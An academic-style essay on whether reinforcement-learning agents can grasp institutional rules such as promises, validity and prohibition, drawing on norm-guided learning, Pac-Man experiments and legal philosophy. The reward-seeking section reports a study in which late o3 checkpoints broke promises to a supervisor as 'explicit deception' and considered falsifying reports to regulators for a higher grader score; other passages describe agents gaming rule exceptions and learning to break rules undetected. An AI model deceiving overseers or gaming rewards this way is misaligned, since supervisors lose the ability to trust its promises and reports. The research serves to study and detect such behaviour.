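*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests a way to broaden such notions. On one theory, asserting something commits the speaker to withdrawing it if it turns out to be untrue. The book proposes checking whether machine-learning systems can follow norms like this, and adapting the human notion of assertion to fit them. One could treat promising similarly, counting an agent as committed if it tried to do what it had promised, admitted any failure and made amends. Reward could train an agent to do each of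 these.

The debate confuses whether the chatbot's words create a promise with whether that promise gives the chatbot itself a reason to act. The committee's rules separate these questions. The first depends on institutional power. If the law lets a company make promises through software, the customer has a valid claim to the refund, even if the software has no reasons for anything. A good promise must also meet other conditions, such as the speaker being able to keep it, and *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies these to language-model agents. The sceptical argument is about the second question, which neither the law nor these conditions settle.

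### Does training by reward produce a reward maximiser?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained by reward need not pursue reward. If the committee's learner stops learning and its policy stays fixed, it will keep raising its hand in meetings even after the rewards stop, whereas a pure reward maximiser that knew they had stopped would keep its hand down.

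In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known example in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. An agent rewarded for keeping promises might likewise come to care about promises, pleasing its supervisor, or something else that coincided with both in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself, or more so. What a trained agent pursues is therefore an empirical question.

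Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether a model aims to do what its developers intend or to get a high score. Both kinds of model act alike whenever the grader, the automated process that scores answers in training, rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that treated the grader's preferences as established fact, because a model may disbelieve a prompt describing those preferences or recognise it as a test.

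They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain feature, such as double quotation marks in computer code, and that another authority preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (rate of the feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the feature when the other authority prefers it)

Including the other authority controls for a confound. If a model learned only that the grader liked double quotation marks, it might infer that users liked them too and use them for the users' sake.

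The team applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other authorities.

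In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

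The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed in an honest grader, but only 13% of the time with the other belief. Researchers who saw it only with the first belief would have missed this difference. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. Searle's objection to the agent with the built-in penalty would predict this result.

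In one transcript, the late checkpoint described its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and then carried it out. The transcript shows that a model can represent a promise as a promise and break it for a score, much like Roversi's bad man. Højmark and colleagues selected it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a late checkpoint that was supposed to give a random odd number. Stray text next to the request mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

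To check the method, the team also tried it on models with known tendencies. On one feature, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests had an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original model. The method was less reliable for a model trained to please users, whose results slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The results for o3 come from a single training run.

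These experiments make it harder to dismiss the premise that training by reward produces reward maximisers, but they don't establish it. Even the late checkpoint sometimes acted against what it believed the grader wanted, and the early one was far less sensitive to the grader. More training of this kind seems to have made the model more like the reward maximiser the sceptic describes, though other training might make a model less like one.

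The experiments also do not show how much the promise itself influenced the model. The early checkpoint kept its promise even when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but in that case it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It could have been following the leadership, and the invented documents may have made honesty more salient in general. To find out whether the promise was a reason in itself, researchers would have to keep the model's beliefs about every authority the same and change only whether it had made a promise.

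## The view that the institution should hold the rules, not the learner

On the institutional view, artificial agents could take part in an institution while a separate component holds and applies the constitutive rules. The agent would only have to learn what follows from its actions. Members of the committee can already take part in this way. The chair decides whether a raised hand was a vote, the secretary records it, and the treasurer pays the roofer, so a member who has never read the rules can still cast a valid vote. People who run an institution may not need to know whether a promise gives an agent a reason in itself.

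Engineers like this arrangement partly because people can read and correct a rule book much more easily than a table of learned values. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives the example of a ban on opening a certain medical file. The ban alone doesn't include a reason. Two rules could replace it: opening the file counts as violating patient privacy, and nobody may violate patient privacy. Anyone who checks the agent's record can then see why it left the file alone. Neither rule alone forbids opening the file, so on this view the separate component has to combine them.

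### From a red light to a penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a detailed version of this approach, called norm-guided reinforcement learning. The method relies on a program called the normative supervisor, which Neufeld and three colleagues introduced a year earlier.

A self-driving car might have to apply two traffic rules. Cars may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right at one if it is safe. Human drivers understand that the permission is an exception to the ban. A program also needs the rule that turning right counts as proceeding, because otherwise nothing connects the permission to the ban. It needs a definition of "safe" too, so the designer might add that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

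Neufeld writes such rules in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which some rules can override others. The traffic rules would look roughly like this:

| Rule | Kind | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Turning right counts as proceeding | Constitutive | turn right → proceed |
| Moving within a metre of an object counts as unsafe | Constitutive | within a metre → not safe |
| Cars must not proceed at a red light | Regulative | red ⇒ must not proceed |
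| Cars may turn right at a red light if it is safe | Regulative (permission) | red, safe ⇝ may turn right |

A rule with a single arrow has no exceptions, while one with a double arrow holds unless something overrides it. A rule with a wavy arrow can only block another rule's conclusion.

During training, the supervisor checks each action as follows:

1. **Labels.** A labelling function turns the state into statements, such as "the light is red" and "a cyclist is half a metre to the right". The supervisor treats the true ones as facts, along with the negations of the false ones.
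2. **Rules.** The supervisor adds the constitutive and regulative rules. It also adds that taking one action counts as not taking any other, so a duty to brake rules out turning.
3. **Proof.** A theorem prover called SPINdle works out what follows. The supervisor looks for a single conclusion, that the rules forbid the action the agent has chosen.
4. **Penalty.** If SPINdle proves this, the agent receives −1. Otherwise it receives 0.
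5. **Update.** The agent keeps one table of values for its ordinary reward and another for penalties. It updates both by the usual rule, with *r* standing for the reward in one table and the penalty in the other:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

This is the update from the land game with one added term, the discounted value of the best next action. This term lets a penalty affect the values of the actions that led up to it.

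While the cyclist is there, turning right is unsafe, so the exception does not apply. Turning right counts as proceeding, which the red light forbids, so the agent receives −1. Once the cyclist has gone, the exception applies and blocks the ban, so the penalty is 0. In both cases, the agent receives only the penalty, without the reasoning that produced it.

To choose an action, the agent has to combine its two tables. One method is to multiply the penalties by a weight *w* and then add the two tables. If turning in front of the cyclist saves time worth 5, its total is 5 − *w*, compared with 0 for waiting, so the agent waits only if *w* is greater than 5. In the other method, the agent keeps only the actions with the smallest expected penalty, then picks the one with the highest ordinary value.

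Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies minimize penalties. Changing it from −1 to −10 multiplies every expected penalty by ten, which leaves their order unchanged. But if the agent adds its tables together, the designer still has to find a large enough *w*, and Neufeld uses an existing algorithm to find it.

### A benevolent Pac-Man

Neufeld tested the method on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The maze had 15 squares, 11 food pellets and one blue ghost that moved at random. Pac-Man gained 500 points for eating all the food, lost 500 if the ghost caught him, and lost one point per step. A special pellet made the ghost scared, and Pac-Man could then eat the ghost for another 200 points.

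Earlier researchers had studied a "vegan" Pac-Man, which a plain rule forbids to eat ghosts. Neufeld replaced this with a duty to be benevolent and a series of constitutive rules:

- Moving onto a scared ghost's square counts as eating the ghost.
- Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.
- Eating a person counts as not being benevolent.

Neufeld reports that this produces the same behaviour as the plain ban. No trial compared the two side by side, but the result is to be expected, since both sets of rules penalise the same moves.

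The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. In some tests the supervisor also removed forbidden moves from the agent's options at each step. Both methods of combining the tables led to the same policy, so the results table gives one figure for both.

| Training | Filter during play? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
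| Points and penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone cut the number of ghosts eaten to about a sixth but did not eliminate the habit. The filter eliminated it, but an agent trained only for points won fewer than half its games with the filter on. Neufeld compares this agent to a car that detects that a road is private only on reaching it and has to turn back, when it could have taken another route from the start. Combining penalties with the filter worked best. Pac-Man ate only one ghost in those 1,000 games, by accident, when it ran into him just as he ate the special pellet.

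This is good evidence for having an external component, but not for leaving everything to it, because the agent played much better when its own values reflected the consequences of the rules. In the dissertation, Neufeld also tried removing forbidden moves during training. This worked in ideal conditions, but in unusual situations, such as when every available move broke some rule, it either had little effect or helped the agent learn to break rules undetected.

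### A change that the learner cannot see

A rule book is easy to change. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, agents trained under the new rules played exactly like the agent trained only for points, eating the same average of 0.851 ghosts per game.

A larger maze, with a blue ghost and an orange one, caused more trouble. It had too many states to list a value for each in a table, so the agent estimated values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts one step away. Neufeld first forbade Pac-Man to eat either ghost, then permitted it to eat the blue one.

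| Training | Rules | Features for nearby ghosts | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | None | Combined | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| Points and penalties | Both protected | Combined | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Points and penalties | Blue permitted | Combined | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Points and penalties | Blue permitted | Separate for each colour | 0.813 | 0.020 |
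| Points only, with filter | Blue permitted | Combined | 0.831 | 0 |

At first, the permission made almost no difference to the agent that learned from penalties. The supervisor had stopped penalising it for eating blue ghosts, but the agent's features did not distinguish blue ghosts from orange ones. The agent began to use the permission only after Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each colour. The filter needed no such change because the supervisor applied the new rule directly.

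So the learner does not need to know why blue ghosts and orange ghosts differ in status, but it must be able to tell them apart. Neufeld warns that choosing suitable features by hand could become unfeasible in more complex settings. The agents in the table added their values together. An agent that instead put penalties first stayed at its starting point, where it could not break any rules.

Neufeld's dissertation describes two ways to let Pac-Man eat orange ghosts but no others. The designer can delete the rule that eating an orange ghost counts as eating a ghost, or keep that rule and add a permission to eat orange ghosts. Pac-Man behaves the same in either case. As with Boella and van der Torre's fenced fields, the choice would matter if something else, such as a tax on eating ghosts, also depended on what counts as eating a ghost.

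### Bad, worse and excused

A penalty that is always −1 or 0 cannot distinguish a minor breach from a serious one. Suppose a driver must stop at a crossing, or at least sound the horn if they fail to stop. Norm-guided learning gives an agent that drives on the same −1 whether or not it sounds the horn, so the agent has no reason to sound it. Neufeld suggests larger penalties for actions that violate more rules.

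Other logics handle such cases more easily. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses answer set programming, which generates consistent sets of conclusions and ranks them by the importance of the rules they break. In one test case, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. By the sea, a fence of any colour is allowed. The program gets this right, and the method performed similarly to earlier work when used to filter Pac-Man's moves. The theorem prover can therefore be replaced, and some limits of norm-guided learning come from the logic and penalty that Neufeld chose.

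A deeper problem is that an agent may be able to escape a rule at will by creating a situation in which a more important rule overrides it. If a parent has to speed to get a dying child to hospital, for example, the duty to save the child overrides the speed limit, and the supervisor gives no penalty. Neufeld thinks this is right when the conflict is outside the agent's control, but doubts that it is when the agent's own actions created the conflict.

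### Making an exception for oneself

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls following a rule while defeating its purpose norm avoidance. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

In another version of the Pac-Man game, the rules forbid eating ghosts, except that Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost next to him to protect himself. If eating a ghost earns 200 points and each step loses one, the agent gains points even by making a long detour to stand next to a scared orange ghost and eat it. The supervisor would apply the rules correctly at every step and never give a penalty. The agent would be learning how the institution responds and acting accordingly, as the institutional view requires.

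Under Alcaraz's definition, an agent avoids a norm when an exception has stopped the norm from applying and the agent then does what the norm would have forbidden, without an excuse. One excuse is that the exception had an external cause and the agent could not have reached its goal while complying with the norm. The other is that the exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and every compliant path would have triggered it. As worded, the definition requires both excuses, but in Alcaraz's test cases either one is enough.

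To detect norm avoidance, the agent learns several values in addition to its ordinary reward:

| Value | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| *C*, non-compliance | Whether the agent will do what the norm forbids, ignoring any exception |
| *D*, defeat | Whether an exception will stop the norm from applying |
| *V*, violation | Whether the agent will do what the norm forbids without an exception |
| *C*†, self-excused non-compliance | Whether the agent will fail to comply after causing the exception itself |
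| *G*, goals | How many of the designer's goals the agent will reach |

At each step, the signals for *C* (non-compliance) and *D* (an exception) are −1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The signal for a violation is min(0, *C* − *D*), so non-compliance gives −1 without an exception and −1 − (−1) = 0 with one. The estimates for norms use the worst signal along a path rather than the total, because a total would make a single exception look worse the longer it lasted.

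An agent is responsible for an exception if it could have chosen an action less likely to lead to it. For example, a tram that waits at a stop is responsible for running late if it could have left on time.

Alcaraz compares three agents that rank these values in a fixed order and use each value only to break ties on the ones before it. Lex first minimises violations, then minimises self-excused non-compliance, and finally maximises reward. Before maximising reward, Lex-C also tries to reach as many goals as possible and then to comply even with norms that no longer apply. Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but incurs no penalty for causing an exception while pursuing a goal by a compliant route.

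The test environments are six small decision problems without any randomness:

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked; it is, and there is no detour | Use the pavement | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, but with a detour | Take the detour | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A household may buy from the national grid only if it uses less shared energy than is optimal | Use the optimal amount and buy nothing | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
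| The same, but the household can give shared energy to neighbours | Give energy away, then buy | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | Leave on time | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, but waiting at a busy stop serves more passengers | Wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Lex-O passes all six tests, while an agent that maximises only reward passes one. But Alcaraz built the tests from the conditions in the definition, such as whether the agent caused the exception and whether it had a compliant alternative, so the results show that the methods implement the definition, but not that they would catch an unforeseen loophole. The methods also do not cover agents that create exceptions for each other, as two trams could by taking turns to block the line.

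The two energy cases also show how much depends on the designer. In both, a household uses less shared energy and then buys from the grid. This is norm avoidance in one case but acceptable in the other, because there the designer made helping the neighbours a goal. Alcaraz recognises that some people may disagree about the second case and suggests Lex-C for those who do.

This solution also changes the original division of labour between the institution and the learner. A learner that only receives penalties can ignore the difference between obeying a norm and escaping it through an exception. But Alcaraz's agents need a separate estimate for each, so they must track something close to the norm's legal status.

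### Changing the agents and keeping the institution

If the institution holds the rules, replacing the agents should leave its guarantees intact. In a well-known economics study, Gode and Sunder replaced human traders with programs that bid at random in a fixed type of auction, and the market remained largely efficient.

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested the idea in Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement where five agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. Software checks every attempted act against the state of the world, then either records the act in a permanent ledger or rejects it with a machine-readable reason. Rejected acts do not become part of the settlement's history.

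Before the experiments, Marsden and colleagues chose five properties to check. There should be only one accepted history, and agents should be able to recover their duties from the record alone. The software should give a reason for every rejection, never accept the same work twice, and never accept a false claim that a duty was complete. The researchers then changed the agents in several ways but kept these checks the same.

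| Change to the agents | Effect on their behaviour | What the ledger accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the mechanism that limits which observations become lasting beliefs | Accepted acts per week fell from 16.7 to 5.7 on average | One consistent history |
| Shutting them down in the middle of a task and restarting them | They recovered their duties and resumed work within 20 minutes of game time | No duplicate work |
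| Replacing them with a language model | Accepted acts in a quiet week rose from 16–18 to 321–429 | No false claims of completion |
| Making them believe in a load of ore that did not exist | About 900 futile attempts per run | None of the 5,455 resulting attempts |

All five properties held throughout. One could object that this was bound to happen, since Marsden and colleagues had designed the software to enforce them. They reply that databases are also designed to stay consistent but still need testing under load. This is a fair answer for most of the properties. But all 2,581 of the language model's claims to have completed a duty were true, so the experiments never tested whether the software would reject a false one.

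The institution prevented invalid acts from counting but could not stop the agents from attempting them, so the agents' own abilities still mattered. When another agent had reserved something they needed, the original agents tried again 42, 41 and 39 times in three runs, because their program did not use the reasons for rejection. The language model tried once, once and three times.

These results do not address norm avoidance. None of the agents learned from reward during the experiments, and Marsden and colleagues point out that none had an incentive to get around the institution. An agent can also avoid a norm without getting the software to accept an invalid act. Every move in Pac-Man's detour to the orange ghost is valid, and a ledger like Copperhollow's would record them all.

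### Who writes the rules and the labels?

On the institutional view, the people who build the institution still have to understand the constitutive rules, even if the learner does not. For example, somebody had to decide that a blue ghost counts as a person and that hauling ore already at its destination does not count as work.

Writing such decisions in a formal language is difficult. Neufeld warns that each rule must apply only in the right circumstances, have the right effect, and interact properly with the others. Even "there is a ghost to the north of Pac-Man" needs a separate rule for each square of the maze. The supervisor generates these rules only when it needs them, since a full set would slow down the prover and make its reasoning harder to follow. Alcaraz acknowledges that designers often have to write the norms by hand, and that finding all the reasons for an exception can be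 even harder. The thesis proposes an algorithm that extracts such reasons from data, so machine learning would do part of the work.

Mistakes in the rules can do a lot of damage even when the agents stay the same. Copperhollow also has a tribunal that decides who or what caused the collapse of a mine face. In one experiment, Marsden and colleagues compared two versions of its rules. One version tracked whether a warning had appeared suddenly, which prompted a closer search for tool marks. The tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases without this rule and in 4 with it.

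The software also has no stake in the rules it applies. A theorem prover can do some of the work of Hart's officials, but it would apply the opposite rules equally well. The acceptance that Hart required of officials would have to come from the people who write the rules and maintain the software.

The labels raise the problem of Anscombe's amateur film again. A prover can show that a member's raised hand is a vote if it is given the fact that a count is open. But a labelling function that relies on faces and words will label a count as open even when the committee is only rehearsing for its training video. The prover will then correctly derive four votes for buying a roof, although nobody has agreed to buy it.

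## Whether reward can tell an invalid act from a forbidden one

When Pac-Man eats a protected ghost, Neufeld's supervisor gives him a penalty of −1 without the reasoning behind it. A designer could give the same penalty for an act that broke no rule but didn't count, like a visitor's raised hand in the committee. The four views differ on whether a learner given the same penalty for both would be missing anything. Legal theorists debated a similar question long before machine learning.

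### Is invalidity a punishment?

John Austin, a nineteenth-century legal theorist (not the J. L. Austin who wrote about naming ships), analysed laws as orders backed by threats. This fits a ban on assault better than the English rule that a will needs two witnesses, since nobody is ordered to make a will. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe one way to extend the theory to such rules, which is to read the law of marriage as the command "Get married this way!", with the sanction that otherwise you won't count as married. An objection in the notes is that a person who chooses not to marry has hardly disobeyed anything.

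Hart gave a fuller reply in *The Variety of Laws*, the third chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His minor objection is that invalidity often does the person no harm. Someone sued over a contract may be delighted to learn that he was too young to make it. His more serious objection is that punishments are meant to discourage something, but the law isn't meant to discourage informal promises. It only withholds legal recognition from them. Hart compares treating invalidity as a punishment to thinking that the scoring rules of a game are there to eliminate every move except kicking goals.

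His main argument is that invalidity is part of the rule, whereas punishment is added to a rule and can be removed without ending it. If a country stops punishing assault, it can still have a rule against assault, which people can obey or break. But if a will with one witness becomes as valid as any other, the two-witness rule no longer exists.

Many legal philosophers think that Hart refuted Austin's theory. Frederick Schauer questions this in *Was Austin Right after All?*, partly because he thinks the distinction between being obliged and having an obligation supports the idea of legal obligation without sanctions less than people assume. If he is right, it is less clear what remains of the law against assault without the punishment. But treating an act as invalid because it lacked a witness would still not be a punishment.

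Hart also discusses Hans Kelsen, who held that every law is an instruction to officials to apply a sanction under certain conditions. The two-witness rule then becomes part of the condition for a sanction. If a will has two witnesses and the executor refuses to pay the legacies, officials are to apply a sanction to the executor. Hart accepts that every rule can be restated this way, but objects that doing so hides how people use the rules. One could also restate cricket as a set of instructions to the umpire and the scorer. A reward function has the form that Kelsen gave to laws, since it assigns a number to whatever happens, and it contains what Hart's "bad man" wants to know about the law. Hart asks why the law should not be just as concerned with the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what it requires if someone tells him what that is.

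Social scientists draw a similar distinction when they use the Institutional Grammar, a method for coding the text of rules. In this method, a coded statement can end with an "or else" (Frantz, 2025, *IG Parser*). For a regulative statement, this is a social consequence such as a punishment. For a constitutive one, it is usually "existential", such as invalidity. For example, if an institution defines a traffic light as a set of red, amber and green lights where roads meet, a device that doesn't fit the definition is not a traffic light for that institution, even though it is still standing there. The notation records both kinds of consequence in the same slot, but in words, so a reader can tell which kind it is, whereas a reward replaces the words with a number.

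### Two worlds with the same rewards

Suppose an agent buys supplies for an office. In each round it can do nothing, send an unsigned order or send a signed one. It gains 5 if the supplies arrive, loses 1 for writing an order and loses 1 more for signing it. In world A, an unsigned order is void, so the supplier ignores it. In world B, an unsigned order is valid but forbidden, so the supplier delivers and an inspector fines the agent 5. The agent sees only its total reward for the round.

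| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an unsigned order | −1 | 5 − 1 − 5 = −1 |
| Reward for a signed order | 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 |
| Reward for doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Is an unsigned order valid? | No | Yes |
| Do the rules forbid it? | No | Yes |

With the learning rule from the land game and α at 0.1, the value of an unsigned order in both worlds goes from 0 to −0.1, then to −0.19, and approaches −1. If the two agents make the same random choices at the start, they receive the same rewards, store the same values and go on making the same choices. Any program that receives only these rewards, however sophisticated, must treat the worlds alike, because its input is the same in both.

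In another world, unsigned orders could carry a tax of 5. They would then be valid and permitted, and would still yield −1. Hart notes that a fine and a tax can take the same amount of money, but only the fine marks a breach of duty. He adds that the line can blur in practice, as when inflation makes a fine so small that people pay it cheerfully.

If the fine is abolished, an unsigned order in world B yields 5 − 1 = 4, more than the 3 from signing. Nothing changes in world A, which had no fine. The agent in world B cannot predict the improvement from its stored values, so it has to try unsigned orders again. With α at 0.1, it needs 16 of them before their stored value rises from −1 to above 3. If it picks one of its three actions at random in a tenth of all rounds and otherwise signs, this takes about 480 rounds.

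Abolishing the fine carries out one half of Hart's thought experiment. For the other half, we make unsigned orders valid in world A. They now yield 4 there as well, so the rewards in the two worlds match again. World B still has a rule forbidding unsigned orders, though nobody enforces it, while world A no longer has any rule about signatures. Abolishing the fine showed that unsigned orders had been valid in world B all along, but no reward in either world shows that they are forbidden in B.

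### What would separate the worlds

The simplest remedy is to let the agent see whether the good arrives, as it does in world B but not in world A. This can still mislead the agent, because some acts are valid only until someone overturns them. In Hart's example, a 1959 Act allowed English county courts to try claims to land only up to a certain annual value. If a court made an order about more valuable land, the order was legally effective until a higher court quashed it. In a similar version of the office, the supplier delivers on an unsigned order, but head office cancels the order and sends the good back. The agent again ends up with −1, and if it notices only the delivery, it will confuse this world with world B.

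Spreading the rewards over time also helps, although the agent may not store the difference. Suppose the good arrives one step after the order and the fine one step after that. With a discount rate of 0.9, an unsigned order is worth −1 + 4.5 − 4.05 = −0.55 in world B, compared with −1 in world A. If the fine were about 5.56, the order would be worth −1 in both worlds. An agent that kept only the value of each order would then have no record that in world B it had gained 5 and later lost more than 5.

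Another possibility is to give the agent a further use for the good, such as reselling it one step later for a profit of 3. That profit is worth 2.7 when the agent places the order, so an unsigned order is worth −1 in world A and −1 + 2.7 = 1.7 in world B. A signed order is worth 5.7 in both worlds, so the agent still signs, but the value it assigns to an unsigned order now differs between them. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also depends on goals with several steps, but it allows an imperfect agent to remain ignorant of rare events. If suppliers accepted an unsigned order once in ten thousand times, even a capable agent might never learn that they could.

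Grimm and colleagues show that the more policies and value estimates a model has to match, the fewer models remain value equivalent to the true one. In a world with three states, three actions and known rewards, matching three suitably independent policies and three independent value estimates removes every such ambiguity, because only the true transition probabilities remain. The office's original reward, with no resale, constrains a model far less than this.

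The agent could also learn from how other people treat an unsigned order, such as a supplier throwing it away. Or the designer could report validity separately from reward. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) study learners that receive an exact validity score for every action they attempt. They call the usual practice of teaching validity by penalising invalid actions "fundamentally flawed", because it mixes a fixed fact about validity with rewards that vary by chance. With a separate score, a learner has no reason to repeat an attempt it knows is invalid. If *d* features of the situation and action determine the score, a learner that avoids every mistake it could foresee makes at most *d* mistakes. In the office, an "order void" notice would let the agent tell world A from world B after one attempt.

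### How engineers treat invalid moves

Game-playing agents often attempt invalid moves, which the game doesn't recognise. Designers have commonly given these moves a negative reward, as if they were forbidden. The main alternative is a mask, which sets the probability of invalid moves to practically zero before the agent chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compares the two methods in a simple strategy game where agents direct workers to harvest resources. Most invalid moves were attempts to command a unit where there was none. The table shows average scores, and a score of 40 counts as solving the task.

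| Treatment of invalid moves | Smallest map (4 × 4) | Largest map (24 × 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Mask | 40 | 40 |
| Mask during training only | 33.5 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 1 eliminated invalid moves, but the agents harvested nothing. Huang and Ontañón think large penalties discourage exploration. Hart had a similar outcome in mind when he said that scoring rules designed to suppress every failed attempt would, if successful, be "the end of all games".

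Penalties can also make an agent avoid a move where it would be valid. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied this in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. One of them, "descend", works only on a staircase. Agents trained without a mask started with a probability of 1/43, or about 0.023, of choosing it on a staircase. Within 50 million frames this had fallen below 0.0001. The agents had mostly tried to descend in places without stairs, where it was useless, and because the network uses many of the same parameters everywhere, training against the move in those places also suppressed it on staircases. For a simplified network, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that before the agent first reaches a staircase, the probability of descending there is at most

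*e*^(−*K*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of actions and *K* adds up the suppression from each training step. In the office, an agent whose orders were void until its promotion might learn that ordering is bad and then fail to order once it had the power to do so.

The suppression eventually wears off. In the largest type of network, agents trained without a mask reached an average score of 43.9, close to the 45.6 of agents that had a mask throughout. But when Zabounidis and colleagues took the mask away from agents trained with one, which had never needed to learn when a move was valid, the score fell to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón's agents coped better without their mask, although on the largest map they made about 150 invalid selections per game, in games of at most 200 steps. Zabounidis and colleagues largely solved the problem by also training the network to predict which moves were valid.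 When the network used its own predictions in place of the mask, it scored 43.2.

This is good evidence that a separate signal about validity is useful, but it doesn't show that agents can distinguish invalid acts from forbidden ones. Zabounidis and colleagues call an action valid only if it is both applicable and safe, so opening a door that isn't there and walking into lava are both "invalid", even though the agent can actually walk into lava. *VAM* (2026), which presents a method for training language models and tests it on chess, also merges the two. The model may choose only from a given list of moves, and any other choice brings a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy becomes the one the model would follow if the other moves did not exist. The difference between an impossible move and an infinitely penalized one therefore doesn't matter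 to an agent that only has to choose its own moves, but it would matter to an agent that had to respond after somebody else made the move.

Avoiding penalties can create a different confusion, between a failed act and a decision not to act. In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (2025), a controller may try to disconnect a power line that is already disconnected. If the system replaced that attempt with "do nothing", the learner would confuse the two, so the system masks invalid actions instead. The office would have the same problem if writing an order did not lower the reward, since a void order and no order would both yield 0.

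### Kripke's problem

The two worlds resemble a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All your past answers fit quus as well as plus, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 correct and 5 wrong. Citing your disposition to add doesn't help, because the sceptic can ask how you know it isn't a disposition to quadd. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models. They argue that a model's success on any finite set of examples doesn't establish which rule it has learned. They also report that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths seen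 in training, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, as one would expect if they had not learned the general rule.

An office that has signed every order so far may likewise be following the rule "sign every order" or the rule "sign every order until next year". This is Kripke's problem, because both rules fit the past orders but differ on future ones. Worlds A and B pose a different problem. As long as the fine stays in place, both worlds give the same reward for every possible order, so even an endless record of rewards would not show which one the agent is in. A single delivery can show this, whereas new sums can rule out one version of quus but always leave infinitely many others.

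Kripke's sceptic also makes a stronger claim, that no fact about your past use determines what you meant. In the office, there is a fact about whether the supplier must honour an unsigned order, but the agent has no access to it. One could ask what makes it a fact that the supplier's rule is the one we think it is. Kripke's answer for "plus" is that a community goes on correcting people's use of the word. Barman and colleagues point out that a model taking a test faces only a fixed record of past judgements, not a continuing practice of correction. They add that the practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't explain what ability produces them. Similarly, suppliers and courts can settle whether an order is valid, but their practice doesn't determine whether or how an agent represents validity.

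### What the four views make of it

The incentive view can describe the difference between an invalid act and a forbidden one, because the philosophers who hold it consider everyone's incentives. The supplier has a reason to deliver on an unsigned order in world B but not in world A. Kelsen's theory can separate the worlds in the same way if a court would penalise a supplier for ignoring a valid order. The agent's own incentives are the same in both worlds, so on the crudest version of the view, which considers only those, the worlds have the same rule. An agent that has learned only its own rewards has therefore not learned everything that these philosophers count as part of the rule.

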